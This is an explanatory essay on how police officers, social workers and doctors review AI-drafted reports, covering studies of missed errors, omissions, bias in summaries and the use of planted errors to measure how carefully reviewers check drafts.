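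A language model's mistakes can be harder to see because the sentences still make sense. In the Carnegie Mellon project, which tried three kinds of generative AI, the AI output described an assault victim who was not transported to a medical facility as having refused transport. An officer skimming that sentence would have no reason to question it, since people do refuse ambulances, but a defense lawyer could use it to argue that the victim wasn't badly hurt.

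The reports that the project's experienced officers corrected contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many errors, including one about a knife in a suspect's hand. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives no detection rate, and the officers hadn't worked on the cases. An officer who had been there would probably remember whether a suspect held a knife, but might not remember whether a man shouted before or after someone grabbed his arm.

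*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a similar experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

Editors seem more likely to fix errors that stand out. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Most editors restored an instruction that was obviously missing from a recipe. But when a draft described a circle in the wrong part of a diagram of a nerve cell, only 2 of 15 editors changed the description. In a record, a missing name or a garbled sentence is like the missing instruction, while "refused" is more like the misplaced circle, because the editor has to check the source to see that it is wrong.

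Checking a draft takes time that busy workers may not have. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* points out that an officer won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct its transcript, which runs to about a page per minute. Reviewing a draft may also leave the officer with a weaker memory of the event than writing the report would. On the RTI International podcast, the criminologist Ian Adams said he sometimes can't recall incidents from his own police career because he never wrote anything about them.

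### How social workers check their drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study gives the best picture of how people review drafts in everyday work. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described it in the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers but also included managers and technical experts, so the number of social workers may be somewhat lower than the 39 reported elsewhere.

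Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the official system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that they saved no time.

Some of the errors they caught were serious. One draft said a person had symptoms of suicidal thinking, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. Others gave the wrong names, or focused on pets and the weather instead of a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

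Nobody interviewed said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. They can't all be right about their own work. People don't know about the errors they missed, so asking staff whether they check carefully is a poor way to learn whether errors are getting through.

British family doctors also differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 users of AI scribes, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their documentation. About 41 percent corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16 percent corrected a tenth or less. The survey can't show whether those who corrected less had better drafts or read them less carefully.

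The public may be relying too much on this check. In the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. They rated the process much worse on fairness and other measures when the description didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. An agency that promises such a check should know which errors it catches.

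### What a signature can be trusted to cover

A second reviewer who has only the text may not help. Adams and his colleagues found that the 92 police supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete than other reports, yet approved both at the same rate, about 22 percent. The supervisors may have sensed that something was missing, but they had no recording to show them what.

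Bias across many records is even harder for an individual reviewer to detect. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that a social worker may find gender bias in summaries harder to notice than a false statement. Someone reading that an 84-year-old woman is "independent" never sees how the model would have described a man with the same needs. Reviewers can find the pattern only by running a swap test or comparing many records.

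An agency can measure how well its staff review drafts by planting errors in them. Suppose it plants 50 errors over a month and officers correct 30, or 60 percent. If they also corrected 45 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 75, and about 30 remain in the signed reports. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Axon already has a product that plants errors, but the Federation of American Scientists memo warns that they don't resemble the mistakes AI tends to make. Useful planted errors would include an unsupported "refused", two events in the wrong order, and an omitted push. Before a report is filed, the software must remove any planted errors the officer missed.

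Given enough time, human reviewers can reliably catch most nonsense and many wrong names, doses and other details they know well. They may miss a plausible but wrong verb, a missing event or a judgment they share, and their review can't reveal unequal treatment across records. An officer's signature is reasonable evidence that the officer accepts the report, but an agency needs the recording to check whether "hostile" was true and the first draft to see whether the AI or the officer chose the word.
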